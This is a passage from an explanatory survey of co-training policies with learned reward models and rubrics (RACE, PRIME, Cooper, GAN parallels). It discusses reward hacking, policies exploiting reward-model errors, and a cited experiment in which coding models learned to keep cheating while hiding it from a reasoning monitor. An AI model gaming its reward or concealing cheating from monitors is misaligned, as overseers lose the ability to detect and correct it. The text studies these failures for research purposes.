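A reward can also become useless without being exploited. GRPO learns from score differences within a group of responses, so it learns nothing from the reward when every response gets the same score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in training with rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria for a prompt. As the policy improves, all its responses may satisfy the old criteria, even though some are better than others.

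Their method, RACE, uses one 8-billion-parameter model both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics. A separate, frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters scores the answers. For each prompt, the model writes a rubric and eight responses, and RACE sorts the group according to the scores:

- **The scores differ.** The group updates the policy.
- **The scores are nearly equal and so are the responses.** RACE discards the group, because no rubric could separate the responses usefully.
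- **The scores are nearly equal but the responses differ.** RACE treats this as a rubric failure. It leaves the group out of the policy update and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for later.

At the start, scores count as nearly equal if their standard deviation is at most 0.03 or if at least 20 of the 28 pairs are tied.

RACE switches from training the policy to training the rubric writer when too many groups have high scores with little variation. A moving average of their share must reach a threshold, initially 40%. The model then writes eight new rubrics for each stored pair of responses. A rubric earns a reward of

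m / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

where m is the gap between the two responses' scores under the new rubric and m_old is the gap under the old one. Suppose the old rubric scored the responses at 0.90 and 0.88, and a new one scores them at 0.85 and 0.55. The gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.30, so the new rubric earns the maximum of 1. RACE returns to training the policy when the average rubric reward over five steps has improved by no more than 0.005 on the previous five.

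RACE is weak in letting the old rubric decide which response should win. If a new rubric scored the same responses at 0.55 and 0.85, it would earn −1, even if the second response were better. The old rubric preferred the first response by only 0.02, and a new rubric is being trained because the old one failed. The judge's weights stay fixed, but no outside label shows which response is better. RACE therefore learns partly from its own earlier judgements, much like the self-refreshed image judge, although the frozen judge limits how far those judgements can drift.

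After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks. EvoLM, a similar method that switches between policy and rubric training every 50 steps, averaged 71.3%. Rubrics from an untrained copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model gave 70.1%. When Chen and colleagues gave RACE a fixed 50-step schedule but kept its sorting of groups, the average fell to 71.3%.

This supports changing the schedule, but not necessarily the trigger. RACE adjusts its thresholds so that policy phases last about 25 steps and rubric phases about 12. Testing a fixed schedule with those lengths would show whether the trigger matters or whether shorter phases are enough. RACE's results also depend on its settings. Aiming for phases of 10 and 5 steps lowered the average to 71.4%, and so did aiming to filter out 10% of groups instead of 20%. Either change removed nearly all of RACE's lead over EvoLM.

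RACE did not eliminate the problem it addresses. All eight scores were identical in 24.5% of groups, and in nearly all of those groups every response scored at least 0.8. The share of groups with identical scores remained steady under RACE, whereas with a fixed schedule it reached 44% by step 1,000.

### The link to generative adversarial networks

Training a generator and a learned judge together is older than RLHF. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while a generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) shows that GAN training is a special case of actor-critic training.

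In their construction, the actor produces an image without seeing anything first. The environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one. The reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's, and the critic learns to predict the reward from the image. This is exactly a GAN if the loss is suitable and the actor is updated only when the environment shows the actor's image.

The actor cannot affect the reward, because the environment's random choice determines it. Better images get no more reward than worse ones, so the true policy gradient is always zero. The critic still finds features that predict the reward, such as sharp edges, which are more common in real images. The actor adds sharp edges, the reward does not rise, and the critic learns to value those edges less. In ordinary actor-critic training, a better action gets more reward, so the critic's estimate can rise along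 with the actor's performance.

Whether co-training is adversarial therefore depends on the labels. If the reward model is trained to score everything the policy writes below a set of human examples, the policy is in the position of a GAN's generator, and even an excellent response counts as a negative example. In Cooper and PRIME, the labels depend on whether the answer is right, so the policy can earn a higher score by solving more problems. The two training objectives conflict only where the reward model makes mistakes, which the policy is rewarded for exploiting and the new labels tend to correct.

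Pfau and Vinyals also note that target networks do not apply to GANs, because the discriminator does not bootstrap. A reward model that learns from outside labels does not bootstrap either, so training it alongside the policy does not by itself recreate the deadly triad.

### Cycling and forgetting

An adversarial judge can send the policy round in circles. Let x be how much more often the policy uses some stylistic feature than the human examples do, and let w be how much the judge rewards that feature. The right values are x = 0 and w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, both change at once:

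x ← x + 0.1w

w ← w − 0.1x

If x starts at 1 and w at 0, the judge begins to penalise the feature and the policy uses it less. After about 16 steps, x reaches its correct value of 0, but w is then about −1.08, so the policy keeps cutting back until the feature is too rare. The judge then starts to reward the feature, and the policy overshoots again. Each cycle takes about 63 steps and is 37% larger than the last, so neither model settles, even though both follow their own objectives.

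Outside labels can stop these swings. Suppose each batch also includes labelled pairs in which the feature makes no difference to quality, and training on them moves w 10% of the way back to 0 at every step. The swings then shrink by about 5% per step and die out.

Forgetting can also produce a cycle. A judge that trains only on recent outputs may learn to penalise an exploit, so the policy stops using it and examples of it disappear from the training data. As later updates change the judge's weights, the old exploit may start to score highly again. The obvious remedy is to keep old examples. Pfau and Vinyals tried this with a buffer of previously generated images, but they could not get the generator to reproduce even simple distributions correctly.

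That failure may be specific to GANs. A discriminator that also trains on old images no longer compares real images only with the generator's current output, so its feedback can be out of date. Correctness labels don't go out of date in this way, because a wrong answer from an old policy is still wrong. Pooled labels worked best in the rounds of retraining by Wolf and colleagues, which suggests that old examples are safer to keep in a reward model's training data than in a discriminator's.

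Pfau and Vinyals list other remedies from GAN training. One is to pause training of whichever model is getting too far ahead. Another, historical averaging, penalises a model for moving far from the average of its past parameters. It can dampen cycles but also slows the correction of new mistakes.

### Agreement on a shared shortcut

Co-training can also fail in a way that is hard to notice, because the policy and the reward model agree. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their April survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that without outside grounding both models may settle on shared shortcuts instead of the intended goal. As evidence they cite URPO, which combines the policy and the reward model in one network. Rewards that URPO generated entirely by itself often failed to produce a reliable judge, so it still needed human preference data.

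Suppose a reward model slightly prefers confident answers. The policy becomes more confident, and soon nearly all its answers sound confident. New comparisons between two confident answers cannot teach the reward model that caution is sometimes better, yet scores are high and training looks stable. Only an outside label that favours a cautious answer could reveal the mistake, and the policy must still write cautious answers for anyone to label them.

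A narrow check can also fail to remove shortcuts. If a program checks only the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer by luck through faulty reasoning counts as correct. Cooper may then select it as a positive example, and PRIME may raise the reward for its faulty steps. Over many examples, sound reasoning should still lead to correct answers more often, but the labels never mark the reasoning itself as wrong.

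The survey recommends grounding the process in external preferences or training the reward model adversarially to find the policy's exploits. APO, one such adversarial method, updates the policy and reward model in turn, as opponents in a game, and does not need new human labels at every step. Competition makes the two models less likely to settle into agreement with each other, but it brings back the risk of cycling. It also cannot teach the reward model human preferences that are missing from its labels.

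The survey also describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning to detect cheating. The monitor worked well until its output became part of the reward. Some models then learned to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning. A better evaluator can therefore change the form of an exploit without removing the incentive for it, unless the evaluator's labels also cover the new form.

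### The case for co-training

PRIME provides the best evidence that updating a reward model can keep it accurate on the current policy's answers. Cooper shows how bad the results can be without updates when nothing else limits the policy. Asghari and colleagues found a similar advantage to updating on every batch when preference labels supplied the outside information.

The extra labels can also take almost no extra work. PRIME already grades every answer to reward the policy, and its reward model learns from those same grades. People could not label the policy's answers that quickly.

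A learned reward can also provide information that the check does not. VerifyRM can credit a correct answer in a format that Math-Verify rejects, and PRIME's token rewards indicate which parts of a solution helped. Kimi K2's critic judges tasks that have no check, although the benefit of refining it on checkable tasks is unproven.

### The case against co-training

If a check is good enough to train the reward model, it may be good enough to reward the policy directly. Rewarding the policy with Math-Verify alone produced about 84% of Cooper's total improvement on Qwen. DeepSeek also used rules to reward R1 on reasoning tasks. Extending Math-Verify to read unusual formats might recover some of the remaining improvement without giving the policy a learned score to exploit.

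Co-training also takes more computation. PRIME trains a second 7-billion-parameter model alongside the policy. Cooper runs a reward model on every response and uses a third model to write the wrong answers. In RACE, each rubric update requires 512 new rubrics and 1,024 scores from the judge, and the policy does not improve at its tasks during the update. A fair test would give the simpler method the same amount of computation, for example by letting it train on more problems or sample more answers.

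Reward models trained with correctness labels could become unstable, but this is unproven. VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy barely changed, and PRIME's reward model improved during training. But training two models together adds settings that can be chosen badly, including their relative learning rates, the age of the reward model's data and the timing of updates. RACE's sensitivity to its target phase lengths shows how much such choices can matter.

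Co-training also makes results harder to reproduce and interpret. The policy has learned from a series of reward models, so the final one is not enough to recreate its training. Tracing a flaw in the policy's behavior requires saved copies of the reward model from the whole run. Reward curves are also harder to read, because a score of 0.5 at step 50 and one at step 150 come from different reward models. Small random differences early in training can change the policy's answers, then the reward model's data, and then the policy's later rewards. Repeated runs are therefore especially important for gains as small as Cooper's.

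The biggest limitation of these methods is that they depend on the outside check. The table shows where each method's labels come from and which kinds of mistakes those labels can miss.

| Method | What trains the reward model or rubric writer | What rewards the policy | Mistakes the labels can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Answers that Math-Verify accepts, paired with corrupted versions | VerifyRM's score | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
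| PRIME | Answer checks and code tests | Token rewards and the check's grade | Faulty reasoning, and bugs that the tests do not cover |
| Kimi K2, on open-ended tasks | Results on checkable tasks | The model's own comparisons | Poor judgement about style, tone or uncertainty |
| RACE | The old rubric's ranking of two responses | A frozen judge's score under the current rubric | Any mistake in the old ranking |

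PRIME is the least exposed to errors in its reward model because the check's grade still counts directly in the policy's reward. Cooper relies on the reward model to pass the check's information on to the policy. In Kimi K2 and RACE, the most important judgements have no outside label. Co-training is therefore easiest to justify where a reliable check already exists, but developers also have the least need for a learned reward in those cases.
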